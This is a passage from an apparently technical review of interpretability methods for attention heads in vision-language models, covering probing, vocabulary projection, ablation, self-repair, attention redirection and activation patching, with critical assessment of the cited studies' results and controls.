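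But chance can affect which heads pass the 0.9 threshold. A head with a true accuracy of 0.85 has about one chance in nine of scoring above 0.9 on 82 examples. If 60 heads all had a true accuracy of 0.85, about seven would pass and look like a rare, specialised group. For decision-making, under 1% of the heads passed, which is at most seven. Those heads could be truly specialised, or they could be the ones that happened to score highest in a much larger group of similarly accurate heads.

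Shuffled labels show how high a head can score by luck. Researchers assign the function labels to the subquestions at random, retrain every probe, record the best score, and repeat this many times. A head that really carries the function should beat nearly all of those best scores. Held-out selection, as in the panel experiment, tests the selected heads on fresh questions, which corrects scores inflated by luck. Jiang and colleagues kept 285 main questions apart from the 1,124 used for training, so no probe could benefit from having seen another step of the same chain. But they appear to have used those 285 questions both to rank the heads and to test the effect of suppressing them, and they report no shuffled-label control. They repeated the probing with three random seeds and got practically identical maps, but the seeds changed only the probes' starting values while the questions stayed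 the same.

The suppression experiments used the top 10% of heads for each function, which is 78 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For six of the eight functions, at most seven of those heads can have scored above 0.9, the threshold behind the 7% figure, so most of the "cognitive heads" in these experiments fall below it. Suppressing the selected heads usually hurt performance much more than suppressing random heads did. The ranking therefore identified heads that matter to performance, but they don't necessarily carry out eight separate functions.

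### Projecting an output onto the vocabulary

The logit lens avoids training probes by using the model's own unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and at the end of a language model it gives each token a score, the dot product of the token's row with the final state. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the same matrix to intermediate states. Applied to a head's output, it shows which tokens that output, taken by itself, would push the model toward.

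Intermediate layers do not represent words in quite the same way as the last one, so later versions of the method learn a correction. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, developed a version for single heads called HeadLens. If o is the output of a head in layer l, the scores are

$$s = U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l\,o + b_l)$$

where U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it, and A<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>l</sub> are the correction for layer l. Che and colleagues trained the correction on the summed output of all the heads in the layer, adjusting it until the scores came close to the model's final prediction. They then applied it to one head at a time and looked at the ten tokens with the highest scores.

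They used the method to study how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts black dots on a white background. To find the heads worth reading, they replaced each head's output with its output from a run with a different number of dots and measured how far the scores of the two possible answers shifted. The resulting importance score exceeded 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads. They sorted these important heads into groups. Counting aggregation heads collect information about the number from the text tokens, where earlier layers have stored it. The correct number is the top word in their outputs in more than 10% of cases, although they attend less to the image. Cross-modal routing heads bring information from the image to the text and give the image more than half of their attention. The labels thus combine a reading of the output with an attention score like those described in the previous section.

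The table shows six of the 20 most important heads. The last two columns give the share of images for which the correct number was among the top ten words and the share for which it was the top word.

| Head | Importance | Attention to image | Correct number in top ten | Correct number on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26 H26 | 0.801 | 0.034 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| L26 H25 | 0.716 | 0.314 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
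| L18 H10 | 0.521 | 0.937 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| L16 H1 | 0.393 | 0.903 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| L22 H13 | 0.289 | 0.538 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| L19 H23 | 0.154 | 0.535 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The interpretation of L26 H26 is convincing because the head hardly attends to the image, yet its output usually points to the right number. The boundary between aggregation and routing heads is less convincing. Che and colleagues present L19 H23 as a typical routing head, but it meets both thresholds, as does L22 H13. By the rounded figures, seven of the 20 heads meet only the aggregation threshold, seven meet only the routing threshold, two meet both and four meet neither. The paper also describes routing heads inconsistently, as producing many number words in the main text but as not directly encoding numbers in the appendix. The researchers say they combined several measures in practice, so readers cannot reproduce the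 grouping from the thresholds alone.

The threshold for aggregation heads is also low. If counts were spread evenly from one to ten, a head whose top word was always "three" would be right 10% of the time, and L19 H23 is right 14% of the time. Five of the 20 heads have the correct number in their top ten in 10% of cases, to two decimals, as one would expect if the same number were always on the list. The correction may contribute to this. Che and colleagues trained it on images for which the answer was always a number, so b<sub>l</sub> may point toward numbers by itself. When a head adds almost nothing, A<sub>l</sub>o is close to zero, and the rescaling turns what remains, b<sub>l</sub>, into a vector of normal length. The method could then decode a number that did not come from the head. Decoding a vector of zeros in each layer would show how serious this problem is, and one could also train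 the correction on ordinary images.

Some of the labels depend on how one reads the word lists. L26 H8 produces "1" whenever the picture contains any object, and Che and colleagues call it an existence detector. It might equally promote "1" as a default answer. L23 H19 produces numbers along with "no" and "unnecessary" when there is one dot, and along with Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many. Che and colleagues conclude that this head registers how hard the counting task is. That is possible, but they settled on this reading after seeing the words, and among 784 heads with ten words each, a few lists are bound to look suggestive. A fair test would fix the list of difficulty words in advance and vary the difficulty without changing the number of dots, for example by making them overlap.

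A head can also be important without producing any relevant word. L18 H10 and L16 H1 are the fourth and fifth most important heads for counting, yet the correct number is almost never their top word. They may pass on positions or outlines that later layers turn into a number. The binding heads in the panel experiment, which pass on the location of a panel, would probably be just as hard to recognise from a list of words. Projection onto the vocabulary therefore works best in the last layers, just before the model outputs its answer.

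### Decomposing many outputs over a dictionary

A list of top words for a single output is often noisy, and its entries tend to repeat one another, since "America", "American" and "Americans" have similar vectors. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, address both problems by analysing many outputs together and removing what each chosen word has already explained. They collect a head's outputs for n prompts and use the rows of the unembedding matrix as a dictionary, so that each entry is the vector of one token. The algorithm, which comes from signal processing, then works as follows:

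1. Take the part of each output that the chosen words do not yet explain. At the start this is the whole output.
2. For every word in the dictionary, compute the dot product with each of these remainders and add up the absolute values. Choose the word with the highest total.
3. For each output, find the weighted sum of all the words chosen so far that comes closest to it, by least squares.
4. Subtract this sum from the output to get the new remainder, and return to step 2 until the list has the desired length.

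If d<sub>j</sub> is the vector of word j and r<sub>i</sub> the remainder of output i, the choice in the second step is

$$\arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\,d_j \cdot r_i\,|$$

Suppose a head outputs (5, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 0) for three prompts, and the dictionary has only three words.

| Word | Vector | Total in round 1 | Total in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | (1, 0) | 15 | 0 |
| America | (0.8, 0.6) | 13.8 | 1.8 |
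| British | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The first round selects "American". Subtracting its contribution leaves (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the second round selects "British". Ranking the words by their first totals, as the logit lens in effect does, would have put the redundant "America" second. Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens amounts to one round of this procedure on one example.

The two methods were compared on Mistral-7B, a text model, using questions from a trivia collection. For the logit lens, the top five tokens were taken for each question, and then the five most frequent ones overall.

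| Head | Decomposition | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L24 H20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25 H14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L18 H27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |

The first two heads are much easier to identify from the middle column, as a nationality head and a month head. The algorithm only lists words, and a person has to decide what they have in common, so the label can depend on which words that person sees. Basile and colleagues call the third head a politics head, but someone who saw only the last column would call it a pandemic head.

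To find heads that specialise in a chosen concept, such as colours or countries, one restricts the dictionary to words for that concept. The algorithm then runs for about 50 rounds, and each head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the words explain. In the example above, "American" alone accounts for 94% of the total squared length of the outputs (77 of 82), and "British" alone for 6%. The heads with the highest shares count as specialised in the concept. Some head will always rank first, even if the words explain only a few percent of the variation in its outputs, so the share is worth reporting along with the ranking. Comparison with random word lists of the same length would show how much of the share is specific to the concept.

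For VLMs, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the image tokens, mainly in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Their labels therefore describe what a head adds at the image tokens, while CogVision's describe what it adds at the answer tokens, so the two may disagree. When they used the class names from an image collection as the dictionary, they found many of the same heads for similar collections, such as two of digits or two of satellite and aerial pictures. This supports the method to some extent, but similar class names would produce some overlap even if the heads played no part in recognising the images.

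Their controls are stricter than CogVision's. In the trivia experiment, they selected heads on training questions, tested them on separate questions, and compared them with ten sets of random heads from the same layers. Inverting the selected heads harmed answers that name a country more than other answers, whereas inverting heads chosen with the logit lens harmed both about equally.

The result still depends on the dictionary of words: if it is incomplete, the algorithm can miss the relevant heads or favour the wrong ones. In Gemma3-12B, many sentiment words consist of several tokens, and with the full list the algorithm could pick heads that produce individual letters unrelated to sentiment, so Basile and colleagues had to limit the list to single-token words. They also note that a weighted sum of word vectors may miss nonlinear structure.

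### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find information in a head's output that the model doesn't use. Suppose the output has two numbers, one for how many dots there are and one for their colour, and all later layers use only the first. A probe could decode the colour perfectly, but changing the second number would not affect the model's answer. Unused information easily ends up in a head's output because the head copies from token states that hold far more than the task requires.

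AttentionLens, an earlier method by Sakarvadia and colleagues, trains a separate translation for each head to predict the model's final answer. In the counting study, Che and colleagues applied it to all 784 heads on images of coloured polygons. On average, the top word matched the model's answer in 40.5% of cases, compared with 15.7% for HeadLens. But copying in the output of a single head had an appreciable effect for only 43 heads. The match rates and the count of 43 come from different images, and single-head copying can miss heads that have backups. Even so, the model's answer seems to be readable from many heads that do little to produce it.

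The information that a probe finds in a head may already be present in the language model's input. Che and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier probing study of counting, noting that a linear probe on the input can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic images. A probe's accuracy on a later head is therefore weak evidence about that head, unless it is higher than the accuracy of a probe on the input. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent either. In Che and colleagues' own probing experiment, accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23. But they had averaged the vectors of all the image tokens that lay on objects, and the average for three similar dots is much like the average for five. The number may have been in the early layers all along, in a form that averaging destroys.

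Che and colleagues argue that HeadLens avoids the problem because it follows the model's own path from the head to the residual stream and measures each head's causal contribution. HeadLens does exclude information that a head computes but never passes on, but it doesn't show whether later layers use, ignore or cancel the rest. This hardly matters for L26 H26, because almost nothing comes after it. The researchers also describe visual grounding heads in layer 1, identified by the colour and shape words in their outputs. More than 20 layers follow those heads, so an intervention on the heads is needed to find out whether any later layer uses the colour or shape information.

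## Testing whether the heads cause the behaviour

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on a head by interfering with the head while the model runs. The most common method is ablation, which replaces the head's output. The researcher must choose what to replace it with, how many heads to ablate together and at which tokens, and each choice can change the conclusion. Another method, attention redirection, leaves the head in place but forces it to attend to a chosen part of the image.

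### What replaces the output

Suppose a head outputs a single number, 9, 10 or 11, when a picture contains one, two or three dots. The later layers have only ever received numbers close to 10 from this head. The table shows what happens when a researcher tries to remove the count from a picture with three dots.

| Replacement | New output | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The value never occurs normally, so later layers may fail at things unrelated to counting |
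| Mean over many pictures | 10 | This is the normal output for two dots, so on pictures with two dots the ablation looks harmless |
| Output from another picture, drawn at random | 9, 10 or 11 | The model receives a false count, or sometimes the right one by luck |

Zero ablation tends to exaggerate a head's importance because it also removes the constant part of the output that later layers rely on. Kadem and Zheng call this problem distribution shift and note that mean ablation reduces it without eliminating it, since the mean can itself be unusual. For example, if a head outputs (1, 0) for objects on the left and (0, 1) for objects on the right, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which no picture produces. Resampling, the last option in the table, always gives a realistic value, but its effect combines losing correct information with adding wrong information, and it must be averaged over many random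 draws.

One can also remove only what the head takes from the image. The usual method, attention knockout, blocks the image tokens before the model computes the attention weights. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the head still produces output and takes more from the other tokens. In the earlier example of a head that attends to a wall, a dog and the word "the", blocking both image patches would raise the weight of "the" from 0.05 to 1, and the head would pass on twenty times as much from that word.

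Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, chose mean ablation partly for this reason. They replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 photographs, so that an ablated head could still attend to a generic image.

Their study also shows how much the choice of tokens matters. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the flow of image information to one text token at a time. This had little effect at the question tokens but a large effect at the tokens after the question, which mark the start of the model's turn. When only three of those later tokens could receive image information, the correct answer's score stayed at 97.7% of its previous level. Ablating the heads only at the question tokens would have made them appear to contribute nothing.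 In other models, ablating only at the later tokens could lead to the opposite mistake, since Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B depended more on heads selected at the question tokens when it answered multiple-choice questions.

### Self-repair

Ablating one head at a time measures what each head contributes only if the other heads' contributions stay the same. Suppose that head A adds 1.0 to the score of the correct answer and head B adds 0.2. If B's contribution rises to 0.9 when A is ablated, the score falls by only 0.3 rather than 1.0.

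| Heads removed | From A | From B | Total | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Removing A lowers the score by only 0.3, although A was contributing 1.0, because the other head compensates. This is called self-repair. The losses from removing each head separately add up to 0.5, but removing both together lowers the score by 1.2. If the researcher measures accuracy instead of the score, removing A may show no effect, because a model that answers correctly whenever the score exceeds 0.5 will still do so without A.

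To measure self-repair, one removes A while holding B at its normal value of 0.2. The total then falls to 0.2, a loss of 1.0, which is all of A's direct contribution. This loss is 0.7 larger than the loss when B is free to change, so B repaired 0.7. Self-repair differs from simple redundancy, in which two heads always supply the same information and can cover for each other without either changing its output when the other is removed.

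The idea of self-repair comes from research on language models, including *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024). For VLMs, Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as a reason why ablating single heads had so little effect in their experiments. They did not hold the other heads fixed, so redundancy would explain their results just as well.

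### Single heads and groups of heads

Kim and colleagues studied ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 200 photographs whose main object the model had named correctly. They first examined single heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the photographs, no head accounted for more than 5% of the correct answer's score. Taken alone, these results suggest that no head matters much.

They therefore ablated heads in groups, with a method they call head attribution. For each photograph, they switched off a random 75% of the model's heads, recorded the score of the correct answer, and repeated this 10,000 times with different random choices. They rescaled the score so that it was 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all of them ablated. Then they fitted a linear regression:

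$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{h} \theta_h x_h$$

Here x<sub>h</sub> is 1 if head h was intact and 0 if it was ablated, b is a constant, and θ<sub>h</sub> is the head's estimated contribution. A fifth of the runs were used only to test the fit. In every model, the regression explained on average more than 77% of the variation in the score, even though the formula leaves out interactions between heads.

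Head attribution measures what a head can contribute when most of the others are missing, so its coefficients can differ from what the heads contribute in a normal run. In the two-head example, if each head is missing in 75% of the runs, A is worth 0.3 in the quarter of runs where B is present and 1.0 in the rest, so its coefficient would be about 0.83 before rescaling. B's would be about 0.73 by the same reasoning. The method finds both heads, which single-head ablation would have underrated. But it makes them look nearly equal, although A contributes five times as much as B in a normal run.

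Kim and colleagues tested the rankings in two ways. They switched off every head, restored heads from the top of the ranking downward, and counted how many it took to bring the score above 0.8. Then they started with an intact model and counted how many top heads they had to remove to bring the score below 0.2. In both tests, the head-attribution ranking required fewer heads than a random order, a ranking by attention to the image, or a ranking by single-head ablation.

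Lowering the score took many more heads than raising it, and the gap was larger in larger models. The same happens in the two-head example, where restoring A alone recovers 1.0 of the 1.2, or 83%, but removing A alone still leaves 75%, so both heads must be removed. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to produce the answer without being the only set that can, and a claim that "these 20 heads identify the object" may be true only in the sense that those heads are enough.

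The coefficients were also largely unrelated to how much a head attends to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in the early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little. This is direct evidence against selecting heads by total image attention, but the study did not examine scores based on attention to the correct region. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph and others only for a few, and photographs of similar objects tended to depend on similar heads.

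These results come from one easy task, naming an object in a single word, and Kim and colleagues say that they may not extend to reasoning or localization. The method is also slow. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, one photograph took about 0.81 hours on a graphics card, or roughly 160 hours for all 200.

### Masking CogVision's heads

Jiang and colleagues also ablated the top 10% of heads for each function as a group and, as a control, the same number of random heads. They multiplied these heads' value vectors by 0.001, which is practically zero ablation, and call this masking. They then used a language model to judge whether the answers were still correct, and also counted how many answers stayed similar in wording or meaning. The table gives the percentage that stayed similar for recognising objects and scenes (high-level visual reception).

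| Model | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 88.75 | 76.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.25 | 65.97 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 67.64 | 63.48 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 38.65 | 21.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.06 | 16.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.51 | 73.83 |

Masking the selected heads has a larger effect than masking random ones in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is 69 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4 points in Gemma 3n E2B. In Gemma 3n E4B, even the control, masking random heads, changed most of the answers.

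The effect of masking varies even more across models for mathematical reasoning. Masking the selected heads reduced the measure from 89.76 to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 90.97 to 64.52 in InternVL3-2B, but only from 72.94 to 72.55 in the larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Masking impaired this larger model much more on other functions. With its heads for visual knowledge recall masked, the language-model judge rated 21.43% of its answers correct, against 79.43% with random heads masked.

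Jiang and colleagues report that the difference between selected and random heads is significant in nearly all cases. In their own tests, however, it misses the 0.05 threshold in 11 of 48 combinations of model and function. The effect is real in most combinations, but anyone who cites the result of zero for Qwen2.5-VL-3B should also cite the result for the larger model in the same family.

### A lost function or a broken model

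A score of zero in mathematics could mean that the model can no longer calculate, or that it no longer gives sensible answers to anything. Comparing the result with the removal of random heads does not show which is true, because a model may still work without a random 10% of its heads but fail without a few that it needs for every task.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B give reason to suspect the second explanation. Masking its inference heads left 1.27% of inference answers correct, and masking its decision-making heads left 1.56% of decisions correct. It would be surprising if a small model had several separate abilities that could each be removed so completely. However, masking the heads for visual knowledge recall left about three-quarters of recall answers correct, so losing 10% of its heads doesn't always make the model fail.

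Jiang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on this model with a different type of replacement, using head outputs from questions about another function, either averaged over all those questions or taken from a random one. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge marked correct. The near-zero column comes from a repeat of the masking, in which the mathematics score was 2.43 instead of zero.

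| Function of the replaced heads | Near zero | Mean of another function | Random answer of another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 2.43 | 37.17 | 17.07 |
| Inference | 0.00 | 3.80 | 14.32 |
| Decision-making | 3.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Low-level visual reception | 6.45 | 3.80 | 0.00 |
| High-level visual reception | 16.67 | 17.39 | 20.45 |
| Visual knowledge recall | 75.76 | 66.67 | 62.12 |
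| Extracting information from text | 62.96 | 35.19 | 35.79 |
| Recalling facts | 57.14 | 10.00 | 12.86 |

For mathematics, mean replacement was far less harmful than near-zero values, so much of the collapse to zero probably came from unusual activations rather than missing information. The order was reversed for recalling facts, where near-zero values looked fairly harmless but the outputs of another function ruined most answers. Scores for inference and decision-making stayed very low under every replacement, so those results are more trustworthy evidence that the heads matter, though they do not show what the heads do.

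The most relevant test is to mask the heads for one function and measure performance on another. If the mathematics heads only serve mathematics, the model should still recognise objects without them. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on several pairs of functions and report that masking a function's own heads impaired it significantly more than masking unrelated heads, which supports some degree of specialisation.

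In another of their experiments, the functions look less cleanly separated. They masked heads for the early steps of a chain of reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and checked later steps that the model had originally answered correctly. Mathematical accuracy fell from 100% to 16.67% without the heads for recalling facts, to 22.22% without those for extracting information from text, and to 50% without those for recalling visual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which later functions build on earlier ones. Part of the loss must come from wrong intermediate answers, since the model received its own earlier answers as input, but general damage to the model would produce the same numbers. One could separate the two explanations by giving the masked model the correct intermediate answers and seeing whether its arithmetic recovers.

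The outputs are informative, though Jiang and colleagues print only a few. After they masked the heads for extracting information from text, one answer was "Your answer here", which reads like a placeholder and suggests that the model had stopped answering. With its mathematics heads masked, the model was asked to add six purple cylinders to the three in the picture. It listed three cylinders, called them two, and answered eight instead of nine. This answer is fluent but contains a specific mistake, as one would expect from a lost or weakened function. A count of how often each kind of failure occurred would be more useful than the accuracy figures.

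Outside CogVision, the results are mixed. On Clevr-Math, a test of counting and arithmetic with simple coloured shapes, masking the mathematics heads reduced accuracy from 94% to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B. But accuracy fell only from 70% to 59% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it rose from 20% to 29% in InternVL3-2B. On OK-VQA, which asks everyday questions about photographs, masking the heads for high-level visual reception changed accuracy by at most three points in every model except Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it fell from 54% to 7%. Large drops appear in only one or two models per test, although the paper describes a significant drop across all models. These results don't establish that a typical VLM has a separable set of heads for arithmetic.

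### Redirecting gaze heads

Redirecting attention tests a more specific prediction than ablation does, because ablation can spoil an answer in many ways. If gaze heads determine which part of the image Qwen3-VL-8B describes, forcing them to attend to panel 4 should make the model describe panel 4.

Gandikota and Bau tested this on 500 six-panel comic strips that they had not used to find the heads. An image generator had drawn the strips so that every panel showed a different action in a different setting. They asked the model for the main action or event in the strip, without naming a panel, and redirected the 100 heads with the highest gaze scores to each panel in turn, which gave 3,000 trials. Claude Sonnet then picked the panel that best matched each answer. This was the target panel in 83.1% of trials, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When they asked about "this panel" without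 saying which, the figure was 79.4%.

The same intervention on 100 random heads gave 14.6%. On all 1,152 heads it gave 0.9%, because the output turned into nonsense. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of heads K and on the score used to select them.

| K | Gaze heads | Image Heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
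| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 150 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Success rose from 36% with five gaze heads to 76.3% with 75 and a peak of 83.1% with 100. It then fell to 79.4% with 125, as the intervention began to override heads that the model needs to write a coherent answer. The peak is probably slightly optimistic, because Gandikota and Bau compared different numbers of heads on the same 500 strips. The gaze score is clearly the best of the three scores for choosing heads when only a few can be redirected. With 100 heads, the other two scores also select sets that steer the answer well, so the causal test does not identify one set as the heads that control description.

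Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads for their control from layers 20 to 35, roughly where the gaze heads are. When they drew them instead from all heads with a below-median gaze score, the success rate rose to 38.6%, though the gaze heads still did far better than either control. So some sets of heads that hardly track the panels can still steer the answer, and the claim that random heads fail depends on which heads one draws from.

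The scoring rule also lowers the control's score, because it counted a trial as a miss whenever the new answer was nearly identical to the answer without intervention. A model that ignored the redirection would therefore score zero instead of 16.7%. But this cannot explain the main result. An unchanged answer can match only one of the six targets for each strip, so counting such answers normally would add 16.7 points at most, raising the control to at most 31.3%.

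Nonsense also counted as a miss, so the misses with random heads could mean either that those heads failed to steer the model or that they broke it. In an experiment that helps separate these explanations, Gandikota and Bau had the model describe a strip while they switched the target panel every 50 tokens, in a scrambled order. With gaze heads, the order of the descriptions closely followed the schedule (a rank correlation of 0.87). A second judge, which was not given the schedule, produced a correlation of 0.59 and identified the scheduled panel in 71.1% of the segments. With random heads, the descriptions stayed very close to the normal left-to-right order (a correlation of 0.98), so the model was evidently still working and the random heads had not moved its attention to the chosen panels. With gaze heads, the model still numbered its descriptions "1, 2, 3" even as their content jumped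 around the strip, so the numbering seems to depend on something other than those heads.

A different intervention supports the same location for the mechanism, though it doesn't test individual heads. Gandikota and Bau asked the model for the letter on a given panel, with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse, and averaged the difference between its internal states over 500 pairs of prompts. Adding this average difference to the residual stream made the model count panels from the right, but only when they added it in layers 20 to 28, where most gaze heads lie.

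The method also worked on photographs. Using the COCO collection, Gandikota and Bau redirected the gaze heads to the box around one object and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image". The model named the right kind of object in 76.5% of 23,452 trials, compared with 25.9% when random heads were redirected. The figures were 80.3% and 36.6% for large objects, and 61.7% and 18.6% for small ones. The control rate is higher for large objects, presumably because the model would often have named them anyway. These results exclude the smallest objects, about a quarter of the total, because their boxes cover too few image tokens to redirect attention to.

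### Control in a forced state

Redirection shows that the gaze heads can control what the model describes. Because it puts the heads in a state they don't normally reach, it leaves open what determines the model's description without intervention.

Gandikota and Bau add a number δ to the attention scores of the target panel's tokens and subtract it from those of the other panels, before the model turns the scores into weights. In the main experiments δ is effectively infinite. They leave the scores of text tokens unchanged, but because the weights must sum to 1, the target panel also takes nearly all the weight that the text had. For example, imaginary head A gave region 2 a weight of 0.4 when the question was about region 2 and 0.1 when it was about region 1. Redirected to region 2, it would give that region almost 1 in both cases. This may also be why redirecting all the heads destroys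 the output, since a model whose heads can no longer attend to any text is unlikely to write a sentence.

With δ = 10, success was still 79.8%, but this value already multiplies the target's share relative to the text by about 22,000. With δ = 1, head A would give region 2 a weight of 0.34 during a question about region 1, which is within its normal range. This mild intervention on the gaze heads had a clear effect, but it succeeded in only 33.2% of trials, against 4.5% for random heads. Testing values between 1 and 10 would show how strong the intervention must be for the heads to control the behaviour in most trials.

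Redirecting the gaze heads can strongly control the choice of panel even if they normally play a modest role in it. Suppose they normally contribute 0.4 to the choice and the rest of the model contributes 0.6. If redirection raises their contribution to 1.5 in favour of a new panel, that panel wins by 1.5 to 0.6.

The attention of gaze heads follows the description during free narration, when nobody is forcing it, which is some evidence that they normally play this role. Ablating them would test whether the model needs them, although the problems of replacement and self-repair would still apply. Patching between paired runs would test their role with less distortion, because the activations it inserts come from ordinary runs.

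## Identifying which job a head does, and whether it has only one

Forcing gaze heads to attend to a panel makes the model describe that panel, but this does not show how the model picks a panel without intervention. Gandikota and colleagues studied this using the paired runs from the first section, in which competing accounts of a head predict different answers.

### Five accounts, five letters

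Each picture is a strip of four panels, and each panel contains a different shape with a capital letter inside it. The prompt asks for the letter inside one of the shapes and ends with "Answer:", so the token after the colon is the answer. The source run supplies the activation and the target run receives it. Both runs show the same four shapes, but in a different order, with different letters and with a question about a different shape. This imaginary pair follows those rules:

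| | Source run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | circle, A | star, T |
| Panel 2 | heart, D | circle, K |
| Panel 3 | square, E | heart, P |
| Panel 4 | star, F | square, R |
| Question | Letter inside the heart? | Letter inside the star? |

Without a patch, the source run outputs D and the target run outputs T. If an activation from the source run replaces one in the target run, the target run's answer depends on the information that activation carries.

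| The activation carries | The target run then | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | finds the star in panel 1 as before | T |
| The source's location, panel 2 | reads panel 2 of its own picture | K |
| The source's request, "heart" | finds the heart in its own picture, in panel 3 | P |
| The source's layout, with the star in panel 4 | looks for the star there and reads panel 4 of its own picture | R |
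| The source's finished answer | repeats it | D |

Ablation could not separate these accounts, because losing any of the request, the layout or the location would make the model give a wrong letter. With patching, each account predicts a different wrong letter, and a patch that merely damaged the model would not be expected to favour K over P or R.

The design can separate two explanations only if the researchers have assigned them different answers. The answer K, for instance, fits both an activation that carries "second panel" and one that carries a position in the picture. To tell these apart, Gandikota and colleagues scattered the shapes over a blank canvas without panels. Copying the outputs of the binding heads, which match the named shape to its place in the picture, still moved the answer to the predicted letter in 97.5% of cases, so these heads can't be passing on just a panel number.

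They first copied the whole residual stream, one token and one layer at a time. At the word that names the shape, copying moved the request in the layers up to 15 and, around layer 20, moved the location in 36.1% of cases. At the colon, copying had almost no effect up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29 it moved the location, in 78.6% of cases at the peak, and from layer 30 it moved the finished letter. Neither P nor R exceeded 6.2% at the colon at any layer. The model has therefore turned the request into a location before the colon becomes important, and the shape word is the only earlier token where copying moved the location.

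### From the word to the panel to the letter

Gandikota and colleagues searched for the responsible heads using the three separate sets of pairs mentioned in the first section. On the discovery pairs, they patched each of the 1,152 heads alone and ranked them by how much the patch raised the predicted letter's score relative to that of the target's own letter. On the validation pairs, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together and kept the smallest group that moved the answer in at least 80% of cases, or the best group if none reached 80%. They then tested the chosen group once on the held-out pairs and compared it with the same number of random heads from the same layers.

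The held-out pairs show how much the choice of group size had inflated the results. Patching the queries of eight heads worked on 83.5% of the validation pairs and 81.0% of the held-out pairs. For the keys, the figures were 85.0% and 83.1%. The drop of about two points is small, but readers could only have guessed at it without a third set. The split reduces the risk that the results are due to luck, but it doesn't test whether they hold for other tasks, because all three sets contain the same kind of picture. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, so their results describe how it gets such questions right.

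The binding heads, 16 heads in layers 15 to 21, act at the shape word. As the first section reported, patching their outputs gives K in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Queries at this word carry the request, while keys carry the layout. When the researchers copied queries and keys together, the answer was K in 95.0% of cases, as expected if the model finds the location by matching the request against the layout.

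The division between queries and keys is not entirely clean. The query patch produced P in most cases but K in 8.1%, so some of the queries already contained the location. The heads lie in successive layers, and later heads can build their queries from the output of earlier ones. When Gandikota and colleagues penalised heads for moving the location, they needed 128 heads instead of eight to meet the 80% rule. The patch then moved the request in 94.5% of cases and never moved the location.

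The location must next move from the shape word to the colon. The researchers found 16 relay heads for this step, mostly in layers 19 to 23. Patching the values that these heads read from the preceding text changed the answer to K in 87.5% of cases. Those values came from the source's prompt, so they could have contained something other than the binding heads' result. The researchers therefore built a hybrid run by changing only the binding heads' outputs in the target run. When the relay heads of an otherwise unchanged target run read their values from the hybrid, the answer was K in 89.0% of cases. When the researchers kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads their original values, the answer returned to T in 99.8% of cases.

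Those two experiments show that the relay heads use what the binding heads produce, which patching each set separately could not have shown. The relay heads are also necessary on this task. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads.

At the colon, the last set of heads reads the letter. It contains 32 heads in layers 19 to 34, though no group size passed the 80% rule. Patching their queries produced K in 74.0% of cases, compared with none for random heads. Giving these heads the source picture's image values produced a sixth outcome, the source's letter at the target's location (A in the example), in 93.7% of cases. The queries therefore determine which panel these heads read, and the values supply its letter. When the researchers patched the binding heads but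 kept these queries unchanged, the answer stayed T in 98.4% of cases, so the location affects the answer almost entirely through these queries.

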